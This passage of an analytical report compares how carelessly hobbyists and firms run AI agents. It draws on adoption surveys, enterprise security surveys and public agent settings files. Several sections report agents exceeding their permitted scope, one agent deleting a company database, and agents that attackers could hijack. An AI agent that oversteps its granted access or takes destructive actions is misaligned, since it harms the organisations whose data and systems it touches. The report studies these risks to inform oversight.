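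An example with invented numbers shows how much they can differ. Suppose 1,000 hobbyists run one agent each, 40% of these agents are reckless, and each agent can reach $5,000. Suppose ten firms run 50 agents each, 20% of these agents are reckless, and each firm's agents can reach $10 million in total, or $200,000 each. The hobbyists have 400 reckless agents, or 80% of the total, and the firms have 100. The hobbyists' agents are also reckless at twice the rate of the firms' agents, so the claim is true of both numbers and rates.

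Hobbyists run 400 of the 500 reckless agents but account for only about 9% of the $22 million at risk. Each of their reckless agents can reach $5,000, for a total of $2 million. The firms' 100 reckless agents can each reach $200,000, for a total of $20 million.

According to the hobbyist argument in the first section, the most carelessly run agents can do little harm. That is true of four out of five reckless agents in this example, but it isn't reassuring, because the remaining fifth can do ten times as much damage as the rest combined.

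Changing one assumption at a time shows what each version of the claim depends on. Every figure in this table is invented too.

| Change to the example | Hobbyists' share of reckless agents | Hobbyists' rate compared with firms' | Hobbyists' share of money at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 2 times | 9% |
| Only 100 hobbyists | 29% | 2 times | 1% |
| Only 15% of hobbyists reckless | 60% | 0.75 times | 4% |
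| 20,000 hobbyists | 99% | 2 times | 67% |

With only 100 hobbyists, each hobbyist is still more likely than a firm to be reckless, but firms hold most of the reckless agents. When hobbyists are careful, each is less likely than a firm to be reckless, but hobbyists hold most of the reckless agents because there are so many of them. The last row is a reason not to dismiss hobbyists, because with enough of them, their small sums add up to more than the firms' large ones. In this example, the two totals are equal at 10,000 hobbyists, or 1,000 for every firm.

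Firms could also close the gap by being more careful. With the original 1,000 hobbyists, the firms would have to cut their share of reckless agents to 2%, one-twentieth of the hobbyists' 40%, to bring their total money at risk down to the hobbyists' $2 million.

Dividing the $10 million evenly among a firm's agents probably understates how much money the firms put at risk. Agents in the same company often use the same systems, and if all 50 could reach one customer database worth $10 million, a single reckless agent would put the whole sum at risk. Ten reckless agents in each firm would then expose all ten databases, or $100 million, and the hobbyists' share would drop to about 2%. If all the reckless agents were in two badly run firms, the total would stay at $20 million. Estimating the harm therefore requires knowing how reckless agents are spread across firms, as well as how common they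 are and what each agent can reach.

A dollar figure also leaves out harms such as a leaked medical record. Capping the damage from a hobbyist's agent at $5,000 would be wrong for a hobbyist in Schlicht's position. The figures are upper limits on possible damage, and most reckless agents will never come close to them.

The three versions of the claim need different evidence. Testing the version about numbers requires a count of agents that includes those on home computers, which business surveys miss. The version about rates is the easiest to test, because researchers can ask small and large firms the same questions about their controls. To test the version about harm, researchers would also have to learn what each agent can access, and a company may not be able to tell them if its logs show only employees' names.

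## Which organisations use AI agents most

In surveys from 2025 and 2026, the smallest organisations reported the least use of AI agents in general, though hobbyists may well have taken up OpenClaw before big companies did.

LangChain, which makes software for building agents, has published two surveys with results by organisation size, *State of AI Agents* (2024) and *State of Agent Engineering* (2025). The consultancy McKinsey runs a yearly international survey, and *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reported the latest results in August. The U.S. Census Bureau surveys businesses about AI every two weeks, and its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) covers six months of answers. The four reports differ in who was surveyed and what was measured.

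| Survey | When | Who answered | What it counts | Result by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain, first survey | 2024, exact dates not stated | Over 1,300 professionals, 51% from firms under 100 people; recruitment not stated | Agents in production | 51% overall, 63% at 100 to 2,000 people |
| LangChain, second survey | 18 November to 2 December 2025 | 1,340 responses to a public survey, 49% from firms under 100 people | Agents in production | 57% overall, 50% under 100 people, 67% at 10,000 or more |
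| Tinkoff and colleagues | 4 May to 8 June 2026 | 1,719 people in 97 countries; recruitment not stated | Scaling agents in at least one business function | 22% below $1 billion in revenue, 40% above |
| U.S. Census Bureau | 14 December 2025 to 3 May 2026 | Nationally representative sample of US businesses | Any use of AI in the past two weeks | Under 20% at four employees or fewer, 37% at 250 or more |

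### The gap below 100 people

In LangChain's 2024 survey, mid-sized firms were the most likely to have AI agents in production, meaning in live use. The rate was 63% among respondents at companies with 100 to 2,000 people, compared with 51% across the whole sample. Since these companies supplied 22% of the sample, the rate among all other respondents, from start-ups to the largest corporations, must have averaged about 48%.

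By late 2025 the largest firms were 17 points ahead of the smallest, but probably not far ahead of mid-sized ones. A similar calculation gives about 64% for companies with 100 to 10,000 people, compared with 67% for the largest, so the gap seems to have been mainly between the smallest firms and the rest.

Another 36% of respondents at firms with under 100 people were developing an agent that they planned to put into production, compared with 24% at firms with 10,000 or more. If all those plans worked out, the gap in production use would shrink to five points. But such plans are a poor guide to later use. In the 2024 survey, 78% had active plans to put agents into production soon, and a year later only 57% of a similar group had any in production.

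About 120 of the 1,340 respondents in the second survey worked at the largest firms. If LangChain's sample were random, the margin of error on the 17-point gap would be about nine points either way and the gap would probably be real, but the sample was not random. Anyone could answer, 63% of respondents worked in technology, and people who build agents are more likely than others to finish a long survey from a company whose tools they use.

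This raises every figure, and it may raise small firms' figures the most. A respondent from a ten-person company may well have built its agent, while at a corporation with 50,000 staff, many people who have built nothing will know of a team that has. If so, the true gap between small and large firms is wider than 17 points.

Other surveys of technical people have the same problem. In *The State of Agentic AI Report*, Docker, which makes tools for packaging and running software, reports that 60% of organisations have agents in production, but says the figure may look high because it deliberately sampled developers and other technical staff. Results also depend on how strictly researchers treat the answers. The academic study *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) surveyed practitioners who were actively building agents, and only 86 of its 306 responses (28%) explicitly reported a system in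 production or in a pilot.

Asking organisations whether they use agents at all also favours large ones, because they have more teams that might run one. Suppose every ten-person team has a 5% chance of running an agent. A company with one such team has a 5% chance of answering yes, while a company with 100 has a chance of more than 99%, even though its staff are no keener on agents. Given this effect, a gap of 17 points between firms with under 100 people and firms with 10,000 or more is surprisingly small. Agents may be more common per worker at the small firms in LangChain's sample, many of which are probably technology start-ups. This is a guess, because neither survey asked how many agents each company had.

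### Large companies move from trials to wider use

LangChain seems not to have published a 2026 edition of its survey, so McKinsey's is the best recent comparison by organisation size. McKinsey's question is also more informative, because it covers how far an organisation has got with agents in each business function, from no use through experimenting and piloting to scaling. McKinsey defines agents as systems that act in the real world and can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow on their own. LangChain's 2024 definition was looser and included any system that uses a language model to decide an application's control flow, which would cover a program that only chooses which document to search next.

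Among respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue, the share scaling agents in at least one function rose from 27% in mid-2025 to 40% in mid-2026. At smaller organisations it stayed at about 22%. The share of large organisations not using agents fell only from 30% to 27%, so most of the growth came from companies that were already trying them out. At smaller organisations, 41% still reported no use.

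McKinsey's "smaller" organisations would include both a manufacturer with 2,000 workers and $900 million in sales and a two-person accountancy practice. Nearly all the mid-sized firms that led LangChain's first survey would also belong to this group. A flat 22% could therefore hide a rise among companies with hundreds of staff and a fall among tiny ones, or the reverse. The McKinsey survey supports a claim about very large companies but provides little evidence about the least resourced.

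McKinsey does not explain how it recruited its respondents, though it weighted their answers by each country's share of the world economy. Of the 1,490 people who answered a question about using AI in their own work, 654 held top executive posts and only 195 managed nobody. An executive who reports that a company is "scaling" agents may be describing a programme that staff have barely noticed. McKinsey also sells advice to companies on how to adopt AI. These problems cast more doubt on the reported level of agent use than on the trend, since the 2025 survey had the same sponsor and a similar sample.

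The gap between small and large organisations is narrower for coding agents, the most established kind. Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report* describes a survey by the company and the consultancy Material of more than 500 technical leaders in late 2025. Coding agents helped write production code at 91% of large enterprises and 83% of small and mid-sized firms. Anthropic sells such agents, and it surveyed people whose jobs make them likely buyers.

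### AI use across all US businesses

The Census Bureau's survey is the only one of the four designed to represent ordinary businesses, and its figures are much lower. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 17 to 20% of US businesses reported using AI in the previous two weeks. In the period ending on 3 May, 32% of firms with 100 to 249 employees reported using it. Use grew over those months among firms with at least 20 employees and did not change significantly among smaller firms. *AI adoption by firm size*, by the commentator Dror Poleg, charts the bureau's later figures and shows use rising steadily with firm size on 9 August, from roughly a fifth of the smallest firms to more than a third of the largest.

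These figures cover AI use of any kind, not just agents, so a café owner who asks a chatbot to draft a menu counts the same as a bank that lets agents process loan applications. They still give a rough ceiling on agent use, because a firm that uses no AI has no agents. If only about a fifth of the smallest firms use AI at all, LangChain's 50% applies to the small firms whose staff answer its surveys and cannot describe small American firms in general.

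The ceiling depends on how the survey words its question. Until November 2025 the bureau asked about AI "in producing goods or services", which left out tasks such as drafting emails. It now asks about "any business function". *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) gives a rate of 9.7% for early August 2025, under the old wording. Joining the two series would show AI use almost doubling within a few months, but much of that jump probably came from the change in the question.

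Other broad surveys differ widely from the Census Bureau's. Hale (2026), in *Small businesses that adopt AI are more optimistic about growth*, reported a New York Fed study in which 46% of US small businesses used AI. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI. Part of the difference may come from the Census Bureau's two-week window, and part from which firms responded and who answered for them. Comparing small and large firms within one survey is safer than comparing results across surveys.

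Yotzov and colleagues found higher AI use at younger firms as well as at more productive ones. Young firms tend to be small, so a start-up with 15 employees may use AI far more than other businesses in its size band, such as restaurants and family plumbing firms. An average for the band describes neither sort of business well.

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, shows how much the rate of AI use depends on whether firms or employees are counted. From November 2025 to January 2026, 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function, and these firms employed 32% of workers. The first figure mainly reflects small firms, because most firms are small. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, 50 to 60% used AI. These industries hold a great deal of other people's data and money, so any agents there could affect many people.

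### People whom business surveys miss

Summer Yue's agent on a Mac mini would not appear in any of these surveys, because she ran it for herself. The Census survey covers only businesses with employees, so it also leaves out the freelancer who had the passwords of thirty shops. A freelancer or hobbyist could answer a public survey like LangChain's by choosing the smallest company size, but nobody can tell how many did.

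Population surveys cover individuals, but they have mostly been about AI in general rather than agents. The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026) includes results from a quarterly survey of American adults. Between August 2024 and November 2025, the share using generative AI outside work rose from 36% to 50%, while the share of workers using it in their jobs rose from 33% to 41%. Use outside work was higher throughout and grew faster.

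Nobody can work out from this how many agents hobbyists run, and most of that 50% probably only chat. But if a hypothetical 1% of that half of American adults ran an agent, that would be more than a million people. Hobbyists could then easily own most of the recklessly run agents, even if business surveys showed heavy use at every large company.

### Who hands over whole tasks

An organisation can have an AI agent without handing it whole jobs. Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, has some evidence on this. For these reports, Claude sorts anonymised transcripts into two broad patterns. In automation, the user hands over a task with little back-and-forth, or only reports results so that Claude can try again. In augmentation, the user works on the task with Claude over several rounds, asks for an explanation, or has Claude check the user's work.

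The September 2025 edition used data from August 2025. Appel and colleagues found automation in 77% of API transcripts and augmentation in 12%, while the split was nearly even on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer app. Companies account for most API use, so this looks like evidence that businesses delegate whole tasks much more readily than private users do.

Appel and colleagues point out that the way the API works explains much of the difference. A shop might have a program that sends each new customer review to Claude overnight and files it as praise or complaint. No conversation takes place, so every call counts as automation. Staff may read all the labels the next morning, but in a separate program that Anthropic cannot see, so a firm that checks the output would look the same in the transcripts as one that doesn't. Differences in the kind of work are a less likely explanation, because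 automation was the more common pattern in 97% of the separate tasks on the API and in only 47% on Claude.ai.

The categories also do not measure how much access the AI has. Asking it to translate a document counts as automation, though the only risk is a bad translation. Spending an hour with Claude planning how to move a company's customer database counts as augmentation, though the user may then carry out a disastrous plan.

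Not all API customers are businesses. A student can open an account with a bank card, and a hobbyist who runs OpenClaw with Claude typically pays for the model through the API. OpenClaw did not exist in August 2025, so it had no effect on the 77%, but similar agents have probably brought more hobbyists to the API since then. Anthropic also does not split the 77% by customer size, so it could come from a few big firms, thousands of small ones or any mixture.

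Later editions are inconclusive. Anthropic (2026) reported that augmentation was ahead again on Claude.ai in November 2025, at 52% against 45% for automation. The share of conversations in which users simply handed over a task fell from 39% to 32% in three months. Anthropic suggested that new features, such as a memory that lasts between conversations, had encouraged people to work more closely with Claude. Automation still dominated the API, where office and administrative work rose to 13% of traffic. Anthropic took this rise as a sign that businesses were automating routine jobs such as email and customer records.

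Small changes between editions deserve little weight. When Appel and colleagues used an older Claude model to reclassify the August conversations, the automated share on Claude.ai was 45% instead of 49%. This four-point difference is as large as the fall Anthropic reported for November.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* reports that, in the fifth edition's data from February 2026, coding was moving from the consumer app to the API, where Claude Code made up a growing share. API traffic therefore included more work by programmers at a keyboard, alongside unattended overnight jobs. This makes comparing the API with the app an even less reliable way to compare companies with consumers than it was in 2025.

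For the June 2026 edition, Anthropic had Claude rate, from 1 to 5, how much each session left to the AI to decide. Claude Code sessions scored higher than sessions in ordinary chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, on 26 of 31 types of output. The average difference was 0.37 points, and about two thirds of it arose because people delegated more when doing the same kind of task. The typical chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth. The typical Claude Code session contained one human prompt.

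The gap between products remained when Anthropic compared sessions on the same model, so the product probably matters more than the model. This complicates comparisons between small and large users. A freelancer who writes in Claude Code may delegate far more than a bank employee in a chat window, and the difference could disappear if they swapped tools. Some of the difference must also come from the sort of person who chooses Claude Code to write a blog post.

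One result in the Economic Index gives some support to the claim that poorly resourced users delegate more. Appel and colleagues found that users in countries where few people use Claude, which are mostly poorer countries, were more likely to hand over complete tasks, even after adjusting for the kinds of work people do in each country. In Anthropic's June survey of about 9,700 users, people in lower-income countries thought AI could already do about ten percentage points more of their work.

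This finding falls well short of showing that poor users are careless. The delegation data come from the consumer app, where a complete task is often an essay or a piece of code that the user reads before using it. Countries with few users also tend to have unusual ones, often programmers, and a national average doesn't show whether poorer people within a country delegate more. The finding is useful mainly because few others relate resources to delegation.

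*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), the well-funded company's study of its own workforce, reports that by August 2026 interactive AI agents worked six times as many hours as employees. Even non-technical staff would need half the working week to read everything their agents produced, and employees have responded by building tools to monitor the agents. Anthropic is an extreme case, but it shows how little a yes-or-no survey answer reveals about how much work an organisation delegates. A survey that asked only whether an organisation has agents in production would record the same answer for Anthropic as for a dentist's office with a booking assistant.

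### From adoption to recklessness

Small firms could run their agents more recklessly than large firms and still be no more likely to have a reckless agent, because fewer of them use agents. In LangChain's second survey, 50% of respondents from the smallest firms and 67% from the largest had agents in production. If a fifth of the large firms with agents ran them recklessly, about 13% of all large firms would have a reckless agent. For small firms to reach the same 13%, nearly 27% of those with agents would have to run them recklessly, a rate about a third higher. If only agents at the scaling stage count, McKinsey's figures of 22% for small firms and 40% for large ones would allow a rate 1.8 times that of large firms.

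Anyone who claims that small organisations are more reckless needs to specify whether they mean all small organisations or only those that already use agents. Adoption data cannot show what share of either group is reckless.

Small firms have reasons other than caution for holding off on AI agents. When LangChain asked in 2024 what held agents back, 45.8% of respondents at small companies named the quality of the results as a primary concern, and 22.4% named cost, the next most common. Worries about safety were more common at large enterprises. A year later, security was the second most common obstacle at companies with more than 2,000 employees (24.9%), while smaller companies more often cited slow agents. Small firms that avoid agents because they are unreliable may connect them to all their systems once the agents improve.

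Large firms seem to worry more about security than small ones, yet they adopt agents more. They may have found ways to manage the risk. LangChain's first survey supports this a little, since larger firms leaned towards agents that could only read data. Competitive pressure could equally have led them to adopt agents despite their security concerns, and adoption rates would look the same in either case.

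The payments news and research company PYMNTS reported in November 2026 that 89% of the large US companies it surveyed used agentic AI. Yet 78% would limit agents to reading company directories, and only 20% would let them complete tasks, whether with approval or independently. If companies kept to those limits in practice, most of these agents could do little damage even if run carelessly. But PYMNTS asked what companies would allow, and agents may have more access in practice, since one that runs on an employee's login can often do whatever the employee can.

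## What access organisations of different sizes give their agents

PYMNTS asked large companies what they would let an agent do. In 2024, LangChain had asked the more useful question of what respondents' agents could already do. Very few let an agent read, write and delete freely. Most teams either limited agents to reading or had a person approve more significant actions, such as changing or deleting data.

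Companies with more than 2,000 people reported relying heavily on read-only permissions. Those with fewer than 100 gave the most weight to tracing, which means recording each step an agent takes so that developers can study it afterwards. In LangChain's conversations with companies, the small ones tended to focus on releasing a product and learning from the results, while enterprises added more controls of every kind.

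This fairly directly supports the claim that small users take less care. An agent with read-only access can't delete a customer database, however badly it misunderstands its instructions. Tracing helps developers understand what an agent did but doesn't restrict it, so a complete log would not have stopped Jason Lemkin's agent from emptying SaaStr's database.

LangChain asked about permissions and controls in separate questions, so small firms' preference for tracing doesn't prove that they gave their agents more write access. A small firm could name tracing as its main control and still have given its agent read-only tools. The sample of large companies was also small, with only about 350 of the roughly 1,300 respondents (27%) working at firms with more than 2,000 employees.

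Organisations gave up little by choosing read-only access in 2024. Respondents most often said agents were best suited to research and summarising (58%), and an agent doesn't need to change documents to summarise them. A large firm may well become less strict when it wants an agent to issue refunds or fix servers. Read-only access can also cause harm, because if an agent can read confidential records and send messages, someone can trick it into leaking them. A large organisation has much more to leak, so an insurer's read-only agent may do more harm than a café's agent that can rewrite the whole booking system.

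Some of the apparent effect of size may come from regulation. In Cleanlab's *AI Agents in Production 2025* (2025), a survey of engineering leaders, 42% of regulated enterprises planned to add oversight features such as approvals and review controls, compared with 16% of unregulated ones. LangChain linked large companies' worries about safety to the regulations they must follow and the client data they hold. If regulation is the cause, a clinic with 40 staff might restrict its agents more than an unregulated firm with 5,000. However, Cleanlab's figures cover planned features, which companies may not have added yet. Among regulated enterprises, 70% also updated the software behind their agents at least every three months, compared with 41% of unregulated ones, so a careful review of permissions could soon be out of date.

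Among LangChain's respondents who used controls in production, 51% of those at technology companies used at least two methods, compared with 39% of those elsewhere. The small firms in the sample seem likely to have been mostly technology start-ups. If so, ordinary small businesses probably had fewer controls than LangChain's results suggest, and the gap between small and large companies could be wider.

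### What established companies reported in 2026

Surveys of large companies from 2026 give a much worse picture than LangChain's. The security company 1Password surveyed 1,000 security and engineering staff at large US firms in late May and early June. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved*, 71% of respondents said their agents could reach sensitive information, and 40% of developers gave agents persistent ("standing") access to systems and secrets. At about four in ten organisations, agents could reach data they weren't approved to access.

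This finding and LangChain's finding about large firms could both be true, because LangChain reported whether agents could change things, while 1Password's respondents described which data agents could reach and for how long. An agent that can only read the customer database, but at any hour for the next two years, would be cautious by LangChain's measure and careless by 1Password's.

Enterprise Management Associates surveyed 202 technology and security leaders at enterprises for Cequence Security, which sells protection for companies' systems. Infosecurity Magazine reported that 94% were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 32.7% gave agents least-privilege access. If both percentages cover all 202 respondents, at least 61% had some confidence in a limit they did not apply. About a third (34.2%) checked whether an agent was authorised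 at the moment it acted. The others relied on standing permissions, periodic reviews or access the agent had inherited.

Some of those leaders may have had good reason for their confidence, since they only had to be "at least somewhat" confident, and a company can restrict its agents sensibly without meeting a strict standard of least privilege. Still, Christopher Steffen, who wrote the EMA report, thought the problem was the gap between "what's written down and what's enforced", which fits the disagreement between executives and staff that Okta found.

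A larger survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers suggests that companies have loosened their controls quickly. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* reported that 70% now let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. Roughly three in ten would let an agent run a security investigation or change a production environment with nobody checking its work, and 62% agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards.

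The 70% figure doesn't show recklessness by itself, because dropping approval for password resets may be sensible, as it seems to have been at Dayos. The 62% is closer to an admission of carelessness, but it covers all AI tools rather than agents alone, and people tend to agree with survey statements. The answers about controls were perhaps the most revealing. Most respondents agreed that limiting what AI can access matters more than predicting every threat, but when they had to name their two main controls, only a quarter chose explicitly defining what an agent may do, making it the least chosen option. Guardrails, meaning instructions and constraints built into the AI itself, ranked near the top, although IMDA warned that an agent can bypass or forget them.

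Raghu Nandakumara, an executive at the security company Illumio, gave Help Net Security a plausible explanation of how a company can give an agent standing access without anyone deciding that it should have it. He said it is hard to define what a new agent should be allowed to do, and nobody wants to disrupt the workflow that made it useful. Organisations therefore plan to tighten access once they understand the agent better, "but that day rarely comes".

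### Surveys by the Cloud Security Alliance

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit for security professionals, has surveyed organisations of various sizes about agents several times. In one survey of 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026, only 13% reported fully autonomous deployments, according to The Paypers. Most (53%) let agents act alone on low-risk tasks and had a person review riskier ones, and 24% kept a person involved in most tasks.

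That looks like careful delegation, but respondents reported weaker controls for agents that went beyond their scope. Only 11% blocked the action automatically, while 38% required a person's approval and 24% required a log entry, which doesn't stop the action. In Yan's experiment, people let through much of the overreach they were asked about, so sending every out-of-scope action to a person for approval may stop fewer of them than the respondents expected.

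Some agents also keep their access after they are no longer used. Only 21% of organisations in this survey had a formal process for retiring agents. EMA's respondents reported that 30% of pilots had been paused indefinitely or formally discontinued. Many of these had credentials and access to production systems that nobody removed. An abandoned pilot may be the clearest case of reckless delegation, because the company gets no benefit from the access and nobody is monitoring it.

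Another Alliance survey, of 228 professionals in January 2026, measured a problem that Nudge Security described only as frequent. According to Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?*, 31% of organisations let agents operate under a human user's identity, 43% used a shared or generic service account, and 36% gave agents their own identities (respondents could give several answers). Most agreed that agents often receive more access than their tasks need, yet 57% had moderate or high confidence that their own agents' access was properly scoped. ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own* cites a survey for the security company Aembit in which nearly three-quarters said agents often get more access than necessary. The findings are so similar that this may be the same survey, so the two may not be independent evidence.

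None of these accounts compares small organisations with large ones. The Alliance's samples must include both, but its headline figures combine them. The 1Password survey covered only large firms, and EMA's covered enterprises. They show that a big security budget does not reliably produce least privilege, which undermines the assumption that wide access and weak checks rarely occur together. But they give no evidence that a ten-person firm would have done better.

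### Counting incidents

Incidents are another possible measure, since an agent that goes wrong is easier to notice than one with too much access, but the results of two more surveys vary widely. Salt Labs, the research arm of the vendor Salt Security, asked more than 380 security and technology professionals about unauthorised actions by agents, as ITPro reported. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) is based on a survey of 445 professionals in September and November 2025, funded by Zenity, which sells security software for agents.

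| Who ran or paid for the survey | Respondents | What counted | Share | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor not stated | 1,100 IT and security decision-makers | At least one AI-related security issue or warning sign in the past year | About 75% | Help Net Security |
| EMA for Cequence | 202 enterprise leaders | An agent acted outside its intended scope | 65% | Infosecurity Magazine |
| Cloud Security Alliance for Token Security | 418 professionals, various sizes | A security incident related to agents in the past year | Nearly two-thirds | The Paypers |
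| Cloud Security Alliance for Zenity | 445 professionals, various sizes | An agent exceeded its intended permissions | 53% | Cloud Security Alliance |
| Salt Labs | Over 380 professionals | A confirmed or suspected agent action that nobody intended, expected or authorised, in the past year | 49.8% | ITPro |
| 1Password | Developers who use agents, at large US firms | A breach or incident tied to non-human identities with too much access | 33% | Help Net Security |

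The highest figure includes warning signs and any kind of AI, while the lowest includes only actual breaches or security incidents. The lowest is still broad, because a "non-human identity" can be any account that software uses, including one for an ordinary backup script. These definitions differ too much for a useful comparison between start-ups in one survey and corporations in another.

The severity of the incidents is even less certain. In EMA's survey, 65% had seen an agent act outside its scope, but only 29% reported a measurable impact on the organisation. In the Alliance's survey for Token Security, every respondent who reported an incident reported material harm, most often data exposure (61%), and 35% reported financial losses. Both results could be accurate if the Alliance's respondents mentioned only incidents that had caused harm, or if its question gave them no easy way to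 report a harmless one.

All the named sponsors sell products that address the problem they asked about. The main worry is that a sponsor can honestly get an alarming result by choosing which questions to ask and which answers to publicise. Zenity co-wrote the Alliance's questionnaire, although the Alliance's own analysts interpreted the data. In the press release, Zenity's chief executive, Ben Kliger, describes scope violations as "routine for 9 in 10 organizations", but only 53% had reported one. His figure seems to come from the 8% who said their agents never exceeded their permissions. The remaining 39% were in neither group, and many of them may not have known whether their agents had done so.

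Larger companies also have more chances to suffer an incident, just as they have more teams that might use an agent. If a corporation runs 20 agents and each independently has a 5% chance of acting out of scope in a given year, the corporation has a 64% chance of seeing at least one such action, which is close to EMA's figure. A start-up running two agents, each with an independent 10% chance, has only a 19% chance. Each of the start-up's agents is twice as likely to act out of scope, but the start-up would be less than a third as likely to report an incident in a survey. Twenty agents is a plausible number, since 60% of Salt Labs' respondents said they ran more than ten.

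In practice, the chances of an incident aren't independent, because agents in one company often share an account or a bad configuration. A corporation's incidents are therefore more likely to happen together, which raises its chance of having none at all. This weakens the effect but doesn't remove it.

Large companies are probably better at noticing incidents as well. Even among EMA's enterprises, just over 46% could not easily produce a complete record of what a particular agent did in the past 30 days, and seven of the 202 usually first heard of problems from a customer or partner. A firm with no security staff and no logs could truthfully say it had seen no incidents. The high rates in enterprise surveys are decent evidence that agents with real access go wrong fairly often at large firms, but they are poor evidence that these firms delegate more recklessly, because both effects make large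 firms look worse than small ones.

### What the people answering can know

Surveys of agents' permissions are reliable only if respondents know what those permissions are. In EMA's survey, 47% of respondents had no reliable inventory of their agents, yet 94% were at least somewhat confident about how much access those agents had. At least 41% must therefore have been confident about agents they could not fully list. In the Alliance's survey for Token Security, 68% trusted their ability to monitor agents, but 41% said they had several times discovered agents they hadn't known about. Among the 1,100 decision-makers, 84% claimed to have visibility into how AI systems accessed their data, while only 49% could see and audit every action an agent took.

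The security firms that paid for this research have an interest in that contrast between confidence and knowledge, so a study by researchers with nothing to sell is useful. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents such as Claude Code, then surveyed 115 more. Practitioners understood an agent's behaviour mainly through what they could see and review, such as its output, file changes and logs. They were less clear about what the agent decided and how it used data behind the scenes. If the people using the agents are unsure, a security manager filling in a questionnaire probably has an even vaguer idea.

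The study's findings on how people grant permissions are partly reassuring. Participants were generally comfortable with limited, low-risk access but much more reluctant about sensitive data, privileged access, destructive actions and anything outside the task they had set. They also considered the environment in which the agent was running. This is close to weighing the possible harm against the checks in place.

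Less sensible factors also influenced how closely participants scrutinised an agent, including how much they trusted it and time pressure. Salerno and colleagues warn designers that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. Thirteen of the 18 people interviewed worked at companies with more than 500 employees, four at companies with 51 to 500, and one at a start-up. Staff at large companies faced these pressures too. With only one start-up employee, the interviews can't show whether small firms are worse, and the later survey did not cover company size.

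The study suggests that individual developers make many of the decisions that company surveys attribute to organisations. If so, company size might be a poor predictor of the permissions agents get. Even at a bank with a strict policy, a tired engineer's choice could determine what an agent can do overnight.

### Settings files that developers left in public

Records of actual settings remove the need to rely on what people say about their agents. Claude Code keeps a local file for each project that lists the commands it may run without asking, those it must ask about and those it must never run. When a user keeps approving similar commands, Claude Code offers to add a rule that allows them automatically. The rule has to be broad enough to cover slightly different versions of a command, so in practice a rule offered for one Python script can end up permitting any Python script.

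The security company UpGuard (2026) collected 18,470 Claude Code permission files from public projects on GitHub. Of these, 22.2% let Claude Code delete files without asking, 19.7% let it push changes to a remote copy of the code, and 14.5% let it run any Python program, which in effect gives it full control of the working environment. Only 1.1% of the files forbade anything.

LangChain's respondents very rarely let agents read, write and delete freely, so the difference is striking. Some of it comes from the type of agent, since a tool that writes code has to change files and a summariser doesn't. People may also have become more relaxed as agents improved over two years. And they may describe their permissions more favourably than their settings justify, particularly if they accepted the rules one at a time and never read the full list.

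UpGuard's sample is also unusual, because developers normally keep this settings file on their own computers and most projects exclude it from what they publish. The people in the sample left it in, so they may be less experienced or less tidy than the average user. UpGuard presumed that they did so because the files contained nothing secret, but some published settings files do contain secrets. bdtechtalks' *The silent threat of Claude Code (and other AI coding assistants)* describes a separate scan by the AI security firm Lakera of roughly 46,500 packages in npm, a public library of JavaScript code. The scan found such a file in 428 packages, and 33 of those files, about one in 13, contained live credentials.

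Permission to delete files is not always dangerous, since the files may be backed up or the agent may be running in a sandbox. The settings files don't show whether either is true, so, like Anthropic's figures on auto-approve, they can't show recklessness by themselves. UpGuard also counts each settings file as one user, although someone with six projects may have left six files.

UpGuard points out that permission to push code lets an agent work with any repository the user can reach from the same computer, not only the project where the user granted it. This matters more for the claim about hobbyists than UpGuard's percentages do, because a programmer who sets loose permissions on a weekend game may also have given the agent a way into an employer's code. An attacker who hijacked the agent through the game could then reach that code.

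Agent permission files don't show how large their owner is. UpGuard found 8,341 permissions that contained usernames, and some file paths included the name of the user's employer, so a few owners could be identified. UpGuard did not sort them by size. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) describes a broader collection of 6,145 agent configuration files from 10,008 GitHub projects, but the projects were sampled by their number of stars, which doesn't indicate the owner's size. A single volunteer may own a project with 5,000 stars while a bank's public code has none. The projects belonged to 9,357 different GitHub organisations, so nearly all contributed just one, and it is impossible to see how much settings vary inside a company.

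*Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) suggests using configuration files to compare projects that give agents high autonomy with projects that supervise them closely. A better study could use this comparison and add headcount by linking the project owners' accounts to company records. It would still cover only people who publish their settings, and large companies probably keep most of theirs private.

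### Who owns the exposed OpenClaw installations

OpenClaw use can also be measured directly, because a careless user can leave it visible to the entire internet. By default, its control panel accepts connections only from the computer it runs on. Users who want to reach their assistant from anywhere often rent a server and open the panel to outside connections. In *OpenClaw (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, an analysis for the security ratings company Bitsight, Cruz describes how these users work through the error messages meant to prevent this, and reports that OpenClaw then accepted the single letter "a" as a password.

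Several companies have scanned the internet for these panels. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* (2026) counted 21,639 on 31 January 2026, most of which still required a token, a kind of password. Cruz found more than 30,000 separate installations between 27 January and 8 February. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* gives SecurityScorecard's count of 40,214 installations on 28,663 internet addresses. CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) put the number at 63,070 on 31 March, down from a peak of 135,000 that SecurityScorecard reported in February. This fall is less certain than it looks, because CyberDesserts is a practitioner's blog and the scanners used different methods over different periods.

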